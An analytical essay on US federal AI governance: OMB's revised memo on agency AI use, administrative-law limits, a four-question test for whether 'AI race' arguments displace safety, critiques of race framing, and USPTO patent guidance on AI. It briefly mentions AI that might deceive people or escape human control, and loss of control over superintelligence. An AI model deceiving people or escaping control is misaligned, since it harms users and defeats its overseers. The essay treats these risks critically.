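According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases final guidance memo on the government's use of AI*, an agency previously had to keep checking a rights-impacting system for discrimination after putting it into use, and had to switch off the AI function if it couldn't fix the discrimination. The World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use* also drew attention to the duty to consult affected communities. M-25-21 has no equivalent of the discrimination requirements and a weaker version of the duty to consult.

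Most of the other safeguards survived. *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*, from aiforlawyers, lists testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals among the new policy's requirements. The old policy, M-24-10, also allowed waivers, although the National Law Review counts them among the differences. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* concludes that the two policies "share the same DNA". It quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who called the new policy "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place".

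Anex-Ries is mostly right about the procedures, but the cuts matter to the people affected by agency decisions. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal under either memo, but under the new one the agency may never tell that person that AI was involved, which makes the appeal less useful. The new deadline was also a drawback, because the old one had already passed and agencies now had until April 2026 to show that they were following the rules.

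Competitiveness was the formal reason for reopening the memo, since Trump ordered the revision to serve AI dominance. But it doesn't explain the choice of cuts very well. Telling a veteran that software helped to deny a claim has little bearing on whether the United States stays ahead of China. Trump's order also demanded AI free from "engineered social agendas", which probably better explains the removal of the discrimination tests.

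Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, gave a different explanation in the White House (2025) announcement of the new policy. He blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a "widening gap" in the government's adoption of AI. That explanation could justify shortening any kind of paperwork. In the memo, OMB also instructed agencies to ensure that rapid innovation was "not achieved at the expense of the American people".

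Congress may be part of the reason some of the first memo survived. OMB had based that memo on two statutes as well as on Biden's order, and revoking the order left the statutes in force. A coalition led by the ACLU (2025) made a similar point in March 2025 when it asked OMB to keep the safeguards, citing one of those statutes and Trump's own 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. The coalition wanted OMB to keep the notice to people whom a decision had harmed and the public list of AI uses, and the list survived.

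### What the courts require

Anyone suing over the change of memos would have struggled, because EO 14179 creates no rights enforceable against the government. Courts have more say when an agency makes a binding rule or decides a case. *Chenery*, the 1943 decision about the utility company's stock, holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. Later decisions address which reasons are acceptable.

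*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the closest precedent for a dispute over AI leadership. The EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it thought regulation might make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions. The Supreme Court rejected this reason because the Clean Air Act made the decision depend on whether the gases endangered public health or welfare. The EPA had to answer that question or explain, in terms of the statute, why it couldn't. A president's foreign policy didn't excuse an agency from carrying out a domestic law. By the same logic, an agency with a duty to act on a dangerous AI product couldn't refuse on the ground that acting would help China, unless its statute made that relevant, as the export control statute does but most others don't.

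An agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how it supports its choice, whether it is adopting a safeguard or removing one. In 1981, the Reagan administration repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled against the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because the agency had never considered requiring only airbags. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed only in part, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits.

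*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it easier for agencies to change policy. An agency must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. After an election, an agency can therefore move from a cautious AI policy to one that favors speed, but it can't simply discard an earlier finding that a particular AI system injures consumers.

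A court can reject an agency's decision if the stated reason hides the real one. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and had looked for an agency to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called his explanation "contrived" and refused to accept it. But the Court accepted that officials arrive with policy preferences and may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. An FTC official who wants to beat China can therefore still close a case on consumer protection grounds, as long as those grounds are genuine. It is also hard to argue that an agency is hiding a motive if it states that motive in its opening sentence.

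*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' forty-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now interpret the law themselves, although they still respect discretion that Congress clearly gave to the agency. An agency that read "public interest" to include winning the AI race could no longer count on deference merely because the phrase is vague. The ruling also makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old statute to cover new dangers from AI.

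Guidance largely escapes these limits. A court can normally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and an agency can argue that guidance has none. Courts can still review some guidance, and the judge in the engineered foods case considered whether the FDA's policy was reasonable. Decisions not to enforce a law are even harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they can't review them.

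When an agency relaxes a safeguard, often nobody is in a position to sue. A company facing a new restriction has an obvious injury and money for lawyers, but the people a restriction protected may be unable to show that its removal harmed them in particular. *State Farm* was an exception because insurance companies pay for car accidents and were willing to fight the repeal.

An explicit exemption in Title 50 bars most APA claims against export controls. A chipmaker can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, but it can't use *State Farm* to demand a better explanation. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. BIS can therefore tighten a chip rule one year and loosen it the next, citing American leadership both times. Members of Congress are best placed to make it explain the difference.

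## What would show that the race argument displaces safety?

Since American leadership can justify opposite chip rules, the phrase alone reveals little about what happened to safety. Displacement is a more specific charge. An agency displaces a safety consideration, meaning a harm from AI that it weighs or must weigh, if it drops, narrows or outweighs that consideration and the record ties the change to competitiveness. Four questions test the charge against any decision:

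1. Was there a safety consideration to displace?
2. Did it lose force?
3. Does the record give competitiveness as the reason?
4. Would the decision have come out the same without the competitiveness argument?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the record shows that the race argument displaced safety. The fourth question matters because officials sometimes give a popular reason for a decision they would have made anyway.

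### Where to look for answers

The first thing to check is the agency's statute, which may require the agency to consider a harm or not allow it to. The USPTO has no general duty to consider safety, so there may be no safety consideration for the race argument to displace when the office makes AI patents easier to get. Earlier findings, staff memos and public comments can also show that officials knew about a harm. If no law required officials to consider the harm and nobody raised it, they may have been careless, but the race argument didn't displace safety in their decision.

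To see whether a safeguard lost force, a researcher can compare the old text with the new one, as with OMB's two memos on government AI. The comparison can suggest a loss that did not happen or miss one that did. OMB folded independent review into the impact assessment, which looks like a deletion to anyone searching for the old heading. An agency can also keep every word of a safeguard and stop applying it, in which case the evidence is in staffing figures, enforcement cases and waivers. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), which codes AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, cautions that such documents often state aspirations beyond what governments can soon carry out.

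An agency may give its official reason in a rule's statement of basis and purpose, in the findings of an order or only in a press release. The researcher has to distinguish the reason the agency relied on from background rhetoric, which is hard because officials rarely weigh speed against safety explicitly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did so when he ordered the military to adopt AI more widely. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson reported in Lawfare in May 2026. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend.) He also called military AI a race that speed wins. Together, these statements are close to an admission that the race argument displaces safety at the level of policy, although they don't show that anyone skipped a particular test.

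Nobody can rerun a decision without the competitiveness argument, so the fourth answer is always an estimate. Drafts, internal emails and timing help. For example, the FDA announced its approach to engineered products before Quayle's Council on Competitiveness existed. Court rulings help less, because courts reject a stated reason as a pretext only in unusual cases.

For OMB's removal of discrimination testing, the answers to the first three questions are yes. But Trump separately demanded AI free of social agendas, so OMB would probably have cut the tests even if nobody had mentioned a race.

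### Other reasons a safeguard might disappear

A change of administration is the most obvious rival explanation for an agency relaxing its AI rules. New leaders may dislike regulation in general, and if the agency also relaxes its rules on several unrelated products in the same year, competition with China probably isn't its main reason. Administrations have also used the race to justify opposite policies. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chip exports, while Trump's used it to justify deregulation and the spread of American technology abroad. However, a president may choose deregulators partly because he believes in the race, so the two explanations can overlap.

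Some reversals come from an older legal disagreement. An official may have argued for years that the agency lacked authority for a safeguard, then gained the votes to remove it just as race framing became popular. Old dissents, speeches and court briefs can show this. If the legal argument hasn't changed since before the race language appeared, that language probably had little effect, except perhaps to give the case higher priority.

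Lobbying is harder to separate from race framing because companies supply much of that framing. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Even Anthropic, which asked for government testing, urged officials to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", as Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

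An agency that does what a company wanted hasn't necessarily done it because the company asked. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's work for this point, along with Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. In the paper's own data on AI policy, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters once the researchers accounted for comment length. The paper therefore finds little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. A study of comments can't measure other possible routes of influence, such as private meetings, campaign donations and former employees in government.

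Budget cuts can also weaken a safeguard without any change in policy, because an agency with fewer engineers tests fewer systems. There is little reason to blame competitiveness if all of the agency's work shrank by a similar amount. But if safety testing shrank while export promotion grew, someone chose that shift, and budget requests sometimes explain why.

Finally, an agency may change its position because it has learned more about the risk. It may find that a safeguard prevents nothing, or that a danger is worse than expected, as the FDA eventually concluded about unintended changes in engineered plants. The agency should then be able to point to tests, incidents or research that came before the decision. If it cites only the need to keep up with a rival, new knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

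### What the critics of race framing argue

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, published before most of these decisions, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of a race to develop AI and of describing AI development as a race. They warned that such competition could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Their argument is about what could happen, so it provides a hypothesis to test but no evidence that agencies have behaved this way.

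In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace points out that many people can build AI very fast without speed being in their own interest. "We must win" can justify imposing large burdens on others, or giving up on coordination, only if the incentives reward going as fast as possible. An agency that removes a safeguard because of the race therefore needs evidence that the incentives reward speed, not just talk of a race or a list of Chinese data centers.

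Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 manuscript, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes the claim that the United States and China are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can dominate everyone else. Transformer's article, written by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence against it. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national blueprint, focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. China's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI. The Chinese government also hasn't tried to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require.

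The article calls the story dangerous partly because it could come true if each side speeds up out of fear of the other. It also reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but no American agency would record the harm it describes. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews a wider literature that disputes the comparison with the Cold War.

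Abiri accepts that national security is at stake and asks whether removing safeguards improves it. He calls removing them the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a lead will last, regulation slows developers down significantly, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He disputes the second by citing research in which regulation had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged innovation.

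His evidence is uneven. A small gap on benchmarks doesn't mean that two countries are equal in chips or in their ability to use AI, and much of the research on regulation concerns pollution rather than software. But his three assumptions are a good checklist for an agency's explanation, because an official who invokes the race usually takes all three for granted.

Chatham House (2023) argued that race language may do little harm in a national strategy but can cause problems when governments put ethical safeguards into practice, because officials may sidestep a principle if the advantage seems urgent enough. This applies to agencies in particular. Officials may also come to treat safeguards as a way of getting ahead, and a safeguard kept for that reason is vulnerable once somebody shows that it slows the country down.

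### Securitization

Securitization theory, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998, is an account from international relations of how this kind of urgency works. It holds that security is a status people give to an issue, not an objective condition. According to the summary in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), an issue gains this status when someone successfully presents it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures.

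In US administrative law, a security label can change which rules apply to a decision. When an AI decision falls under the exemptions for military functions or export controls, the public loses a chance to object and officials have to explain less. Abiri adds that security language turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, where leniency toward companies looks like the only patriotic option.

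Under the theory, urgency can either weaken or strengthen safety measures, and the result depends largely on what officials present as the threat. A safety test looks like delay if they fear a Chinese lead, but the same urgency supports more testing if they fear a model that could help terrorists build a weapon. Guo and Zhang count warnings about existential risk from AI itself as securitizing moves, because such warnings attract attention and regulatory resources.

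### The case that a lead protects safety

Many supporters of a US lead say they want it partly for safety. If two developers are level, each may skip an extra month of testing for fear that the other will win. A developer two years ahead can do the testing and still be ahead. The same reasoning applies to countries, and a leading country may also be able to make others accept its rules. Krugman's objection that countries don't compete as companies do has little force against this argument, which is about power rather than prosperity.

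Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a version of this case. He told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to US national security within two to three years, but that a pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. According to Transformer, he described an "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay, in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the survival of the free world depended on beating China. He later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, which gave him a financial stake in the prediction.

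NIPP (2026), a paper from a US defense think tank, makes a more specific argument against agreed limits on AI. It says the United States would obey them because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control. It adds that because China is behind in advanced models and hardware, it gains when everyone else slows down. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but it has much less bearing on a domestic rule against deceiving consumers, which protects Americans whether or not China has a similar rule.

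A lead makes a country more cautious only in some circumstances. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a dangerous technology or wait until they understand it better. In the model, their willingness to cut corners depends on the gap in their knowledge, how much performance they give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other. A country can therefore be ahead and still rush, for example if it believes its lead won't last.

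Some evidence also goes against the assumption that an American win is the safer outcome. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players acting as China tended to prioritize aligned AI, and when China won, they had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. In some games, careful safety work came to nothing because a country that was behind started a war. These are choices made in a game and may reflect what the players had read about China, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

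Other critics argue that a sprint would endanger the winner too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when humans would be most likely to lose control of it. Rivals who believed in that advantage would have reason to attack before the leader finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but considers that certainty implausible because deterrence and cooperation can change the opponent's behavior. Both arguments concern a contest for overwhelming power and have little bearing on whether the government should, for instance, buy office software faster.

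Caution can do harm even when no country is racing. Delaying approval of a useful medical system leaves patients with whatever they had before, and a slow military purchase can leave soldiers with worse equipment. Strict domestic rules might push users toward foreign systems with fewer safeguards. An agency that compares these harms with the harms of moving quickly is weighing one safety consideration against another, and it may reasonably choose speed.

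Officials can cite the harm from delay against any safeguard, so they should be able to say who would suffer from waiting, how badly, and what evidence supports the estimate. Similarly, if an agency removes a test to gain time because it claims a lead will improve safety, it should be able to say what safety work the extra time will make possible. Abiri sums up the policy he criticizes as "win first, tidy up later", and an agency that never schedules the later safety work gives up the benefit it promised.

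### From a few cases to a pattern

Even a convincing case of displacement can't show that race framing usually has this effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 agency decisions on AI, 40 contain race framing, and the agency weakened a safeguard in 20 of those. It also weakened a safeguard in 30 of the 60 decisions without race framing. The rate is one half in both groups, so the framing makes no visible difference. Yet a writer who collected the 20 decisions with both features would have a long and alarming list. Prominent cases are especially likely to mislead because journalists and advocates notice them for combining a speech about China with a dropped rule.

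A proper study would sample from a list of all the decisions on AI that selected agencies made over a set period, including routine decisions and refusals to act. Tran and colleagues show how to build part of such a list. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related requests for public comment and kept 40 from 10 agencies. Where comments weren't public, they filed freedom of information requests. They collected 13,698 comments and analyzed 2,664 after removing very short attachments, mass mailings and other unsuitable material. But they included only requests that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. A study of displacement would also need the abandoned ones, because an agency can drop a safeguard by abandoning the proposal that contains it.

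Coders would then answer the four questions separately for each decision. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, is a good model because it codes whether a speaker describes AI as a threat or an opportunity separately from what the speaker wants done about it. A language model did the coding without being told the speaker's party family, whether the party was in government or what the researchers expected to find, and it saved an excerpt to support each answer. Researchers would need to take similar precautions with agency documents, including removing dates and presidents' names before coding. They would also have to replace "super intelligence", because the term would reveal that many documents were written after September 2026.

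Nobody appears to have applied such a design to race framing in agency decisions, though the closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure related things. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares AI governance frameworks and reports that mentions of innovation and competitiveness rose by 35 percent between 2019 and 2024, while mentions of accountability rose by 42 percent and of transparency by 28 percent. Competitiveness language therefore didn't displace safeguard language in that period. However, the count ends before Trump's second term and doesn't show which reason prevailed when the aims conflicted.

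Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025, using a score that is higher when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The closest word was "health" in EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in US texts (0.38), and "stability" in Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by safety, with the United States treating it as an engineering property. The US result looks fragile because the method counts overlapping windows of 15 words. A single use of a word falls into about 15 windows, so the total of 15 given for "robustness" could come from a single use. The study also combines texts from several years, so it can't show whether attention to safety declined after January 2025.

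Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines the argument more directly. She analyzed six Senate hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that participants, mostly from the technology industry, cast alternatives to their preferred policies as anything from "infeasible to anti-American". Her study shows how people used the argument in front of legislators, but not what an agency did after hearing it.

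Researchers who try to fill the gap will have trouble finding a comparison group. Since EO 14179, so many federal documents on AI have mentioned dominance or the race that few recent decisions lack the language. If researchers use decisions from before 2025 instead, the change of administration could explain any difference. The best remaining option may be to compare decisions based on competitiveness with decisions by the same officials that mention it only as background. Export licenses and closed investigations would still be hard to include, because agencies publish so little about why they approve licenses or drop investigations.

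## Did the goal of AI leadership change patent rules?

In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance on inventions made with AI's help, and it replaced that guidance in November 2025. Both versions carried out a president's order that called for American leadership in AI, so the rule changed even though the goal stayed much the same. The office also made AI techniques themselves easier to patent, in a decision that mentions American leadership directly.

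### Who counts as an inventor

A US patent application must name the people who made the invention. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor on two applications. The USPTO refused them in April 2020, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court reasoned that this word ordinarily means a human being when Congress uses it in a statute. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

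Courts identify the inventor by conception, the mental part of inventing. A person has conceived an invention once they have a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention as it will work in practice. A goal or a research plan isn't enough, and building what somebody else thought of doesn't normally make someone an inventor.

When several people work together, courts apply three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998). Each person must:

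1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or "reducing it to practice", which means making it work;
2. contribute something that is not insignificant in quality when compared with the full invention; and
3. do more than explain known ideas to the real inventors.

Anyone who fails one of these factors is not an inventor. The second part of the first factor applies only to cases, common in chemistry, where nobody can be said to have the idea until an experiment succeeds.

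### The 2024 guidance and its replacement

The innovation and competition section of Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the USPTO to issue guidance on inventorship and AI within 120 days. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) quotes that instruction and adds that the office's mission includes "global competitiveness". It also repeats the order's warnings about harms from AI, but they don't affect its answer to who is an inventor. The office had been asking the public about AI inventions since 2019, so it might well have issued guidance without the order.

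The office's main change was to apply the *Pannu* factors to a person working alone with an AI system. It acknowledged that the factors generally apply to two or more people, but reasoned that a lone user must also make a significant contribution. Examiners therefore had to compare the human's part with the full invention, including the AI's part. The office wanted to reward inventors who use AI without "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

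USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published on November 28, withdrew the earlier guidance in full. The office reasoned that an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. The *Pannu* factors for joint inventorship therefore don't apply when one person works alone with AI. Examiners must apply the ordinary conception test and treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The *Pannu* factors still apply among the humans on a team.

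### A chemist under both rules

Suppose a chemist asks an AI model for a molecule that will block a protein involved in prostate cancer. The model ranks thousands of candidates, and she picks the top one.

Under the 2024 guidance, picking the molecule was probably not enough to make the chemist an inventor. Giving an AI system a problem did not qualify her, and recognizing that its answer was useful usually didn't either, especially if other chemists could see that from the output. Her choice would also look small compared with the molecule itself under the second *Pannu* factor. A successful experiment might have helped her, because of the special rule for unpredictable fields like chemistry.

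A researcher has a safer claim to be an inventor if she changes the molecule that an AI model picked out. In *Example 2*, which the USPTO wrote to illustrate its 2024 guidance, a professor and a postdoctoral researcher make six compounds that a model has scored highly. They find that the most promising one also binds to the normal form of the protein, which could cause side effects, so they alter its structure. Both are inventors. The colleague who ran the model and sorted its results is not an inventor, because he used only ordinary skill, and neither is the data scientist who trained the model for general use.

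Under the 2025 guidance, an examiner asks whether the chemist had a complete idea of the molecule, clear enough that making it would take only ordinary skill. The examiner no longer compares her contribution with the AI's. If she redesigned the molecule herself, she very likely meets the test. If she only picked it, the guidance could support either conclusion. She can describe the molecule exactly, and the office accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. But conception means forming the idea in one's own mind, and the model produced this one.

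The notice contains no worked examples that would settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* also criticizes it for not addressing differences between AI models, which may affect who conceived a drug.

It is therefore unclear whether the new rule is easier to satisfy. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* calls it a simplification that fits a "pro-patent, pro-AI posture". However, *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) concludes that a human must have formed the idea of every feature in the claim. That would make the new rule stricter for someone working alone, since a significant contribution used to be enough.

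The bigger practical difference may be in how closely examiners check inventorship. Under both documents, they presume that the people named on an application are the inventors. In 2024 the office also told them to evaluate the file carefully for evidence to the contrary and reminded them that they could ask applicants for more information. It left out both points in 2025.

### Was leadership the reason?

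The 2025 notice fills two pages of the Federal Register, compared with nine for the 2024 guidance. In the notice, USPTO argues from statutes and court decisions and never mentions American leadership or EO 14179. But two days earlier, its email alert *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) said that the new guidance "implements" that order. Jones Day repeats this link to the order.

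The alert is good evidence that the leadership order prompted the office to reopen the guidance. But it doesn't make leadership the justification for the new rule, which would make just as much sense without the alert. The legal argument is also reasonable, since the office admitted in 2024 that it was applying *Pannu* beyond its usual use.

The Patent Act limited what the USPTO could do to promote AI leadership. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) argues that AI systems already invent or help to invent drugs and proteins, and that the office avoids acknowledging this by calling the systems laboratory tools. The paper proposes letting owners apply for patents without naming an inventor. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, took a similar position in 2020, according to Garg and Chagoya Cortés. The USPTO might have agreed if it were free to maximize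 the number of American AI patents, but it still rejects any application that lists an AI system as an inventor because *Thaler* and the statute require it to.

### When is an AI technique patentable?

Inventorship matters to people who invent things with AI, but companies that invent AI techniques face another obstacle, patent eligibility. Section 101 of the Patent Act allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, but courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.

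In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on using a computer as an intermediary to ensure that both sides of a financial trade met their obligations. It held that this was an abstract idea and that implementing it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Under the resulting two-step test, an examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept", something beyond routine and conventional steps. This test can make AI inventions difficult to patent because a machine learning model is largely mathematics running on a computer.

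The USPTO softened the test in January 2019. Its guidance sorted abstract ideas into three groups: mathematical concepts, mental processes and ways of organizing human activity. A claim containing such an idea could still pass the first step if it integrated the idea into a practical application. The guidance predates Executive Order 13859, so the order can't have caused it. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* describes the office's 2025 measures as building on the 2019 guidance and in some respects going further.

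The USPTO followed with an update specifically about AI on July 17, 2024. Biden's order had told the agency to issue more guidance on AI within 270 days, but let the director decide whether that should cover patent eligibility. The update mostly showed examiners how to apply the existing test to AI, with new examples.

On August 4, 2025, Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim sent a memo to examiners in software-related fields. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Patent Outlook for 2026* describes it as reminders about the existing framework, including that examiners should reject a borderline claim only if it is more likely than not ineligible. The memo came less than two weeks after the AI Action Plan, but Kim attributed it to a quality improvement effort that included reviewing parts of the office with unusually high or low allowance rates, according to Legal Era's *Following Squires Memo, Desjardins Decision,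 USPTO Pushes Broad Approach to Eligibility*.

Not every examiner cooperated with the memo. Mondaq's *The Progressively Well-Established Basis for AI Subject Matter Eligibility at the USPTO* quotes one who replied that it was unclear how to apply it because the office "cannot make law". A precedential decision is harder to ignore because it binds examiners and the office's appeal judges.

### *Ex parte Desjardins*

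The precedent came from a Google patent application for a way to train a machine learning model on new tasks while preserving what it had learned from earlier ones. An examiner had rejected the claims as obvious. On appeal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's internal tribunal, agreed and also held, on its own initiative, that the claims were ineligible under *Alice* because they covered mathematical calculations on a generic computer.

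A special review panel removed the eligibility objection on September 26, 2025, in a decision by the new director, John Squires. Other officials had convened the panel on August 8 to review the eligibility question, as USPTO's *Order Convening Appeals Review Panel and Granting Sua Sponte Rehearing* (2025) shows. Squires took office on September 23 and then replaced one of the panel's original members, so Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility* is wrong to credit him with convening it. The review began before he arrived, although well after EO 14179.

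The panel relied on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), where the Federal Circuit recognized that many advances in computing consist of logical structures and processes rather than physical parts. The claims in *Desjardins* were eligible because they improved how the model itself operated, as Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* (2025) explains. The panel first found this improvement and only then warned that a categorical exclusion of AI inventions "jeopardizes America’s leadership in this critical emerging technology". The law firm Pearl Cohen calls this warning a "rare policy statement".

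The panel mentioned AI leadership as background rather than as a legal ground for its decision. Its reasoning under *Enfish* would support the result without the sentence about leadership, and section 101 doesn't make an invention eligible because the country needs it. But leadership may have mattered a good deal as a motive. Borella and DeGroft (2026) describe the *Alice* test as so malleable that officials could reach nearly any result while appearing to follow precedent, and the Board and the review panel did reach opposite results on the same claims. A test that loose gives a director who worries about America's position in AI plenty of room to act on that concern.

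The decision also didn't give Google its patent. The claims still stood rejected as obvious, as the USPTO noted in *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision addressing AI*. The panel used that rejection to argue that examiners should focus on the other patent requirements instead of eligibility. *Desjardins* was therefore at least as much an instruction to examiners as a ruling for the applicant.

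### What changed afterwards

The USPTO made *Desjardins* precedential on November 4, 2025, and added it to the examiners' manual in December. That month it also encouraged applicants to submit eligibility declarations, which are sworn statements with evidence that a claim passes the test. It updated this advice on April 30, 2026 (Rogitz, 2026, *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*).

The Board responded quickly. In *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires*, patent law professor Dennis Crouch reports how often it reversed examiners' eligibility rejections without adding new objections. The rate was 8 to 12 percent for most of 2024 and early 2025, then rose to 18 percent in October 2025 and 29 percent in November. Borella and DeGroft also found, in July 2026, that the Board was upholding fewer of these rejections.

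The figures show a change in the Board's behavior, but they cover only appealed cases from all fields, not just AI. They don't show how many more AI patents the office granted. The increase also came after a new director, a memo and a precedent that all favored applicants, so it is weak evidence that the one sentence on leadership had any effect.

The courts have not followed the USPTO so far. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, decided in April 2025, the Federal Circuit held that a patent is ineligible if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data. *Desjardins* doesn't bind the courts, and Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) treats how they will reconcile it with *Recentive* as an open question. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to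 hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to eligibility for computer-related inventions. A company may therefore obtain an AI patent under the USPTO's rules and lose it when trying to enforce it.

### Do easier patents help a country lead?

AI developers constantly build on each other's methods, so a broad patent on a training technique could hinder everyone who needs that technique until the patent expires, usually 20 years after the application. Small companies might have to pay for licenses or lawyers. The patent office raised a similar concern in 2024 when it warned against locking up innovation, though it was discussing inventions that no human had contributed to.

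Making patents easier to get could also slow American developers down, which weakens the leadership argument. A US patent restricts what people do in the United States, and foreign companies can get one on the same terms as American companies. If a Chinese developer patents a useful technique in the United States, its American rivals may need permission to use it at home, while developers in China need to worry only about Chinese patents.

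Supporters reply that companies invest less in research if competitors can copy the results, and that a company that can't get a patent may keep its method secret, whereas a patent application normally becomes public. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* argues that strict eligibility rules have discouraged both investment and disclosure in medical AI, and may threaten US leadership there. *Desjardins* partly supports their position, because the obviousness rule still blocked Google's claims after the eligibility objection was removed.

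Both effects are plausible, and the balance probably differs between fields. A drug company facing years of trials has more use for a patent than a software company whose product will be out of date in two years. The panel in *Desjardins* assumed that more protection helps the country lead. That assumption is not a serious gap in the decision, which did not rest on leadership and needed only to show that the claims met the legal test.

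### Patents have no general safety test

No general rule requires patent examiners to consider whether an AI system might deceive people, help someone build a weapon or escape human control. There are a few special rules, such as a ban on patents for inventions useful only in nuclear weapons, and the government can keep an application secret for national security reasons, but these measures don't amount to a review of AI risk.

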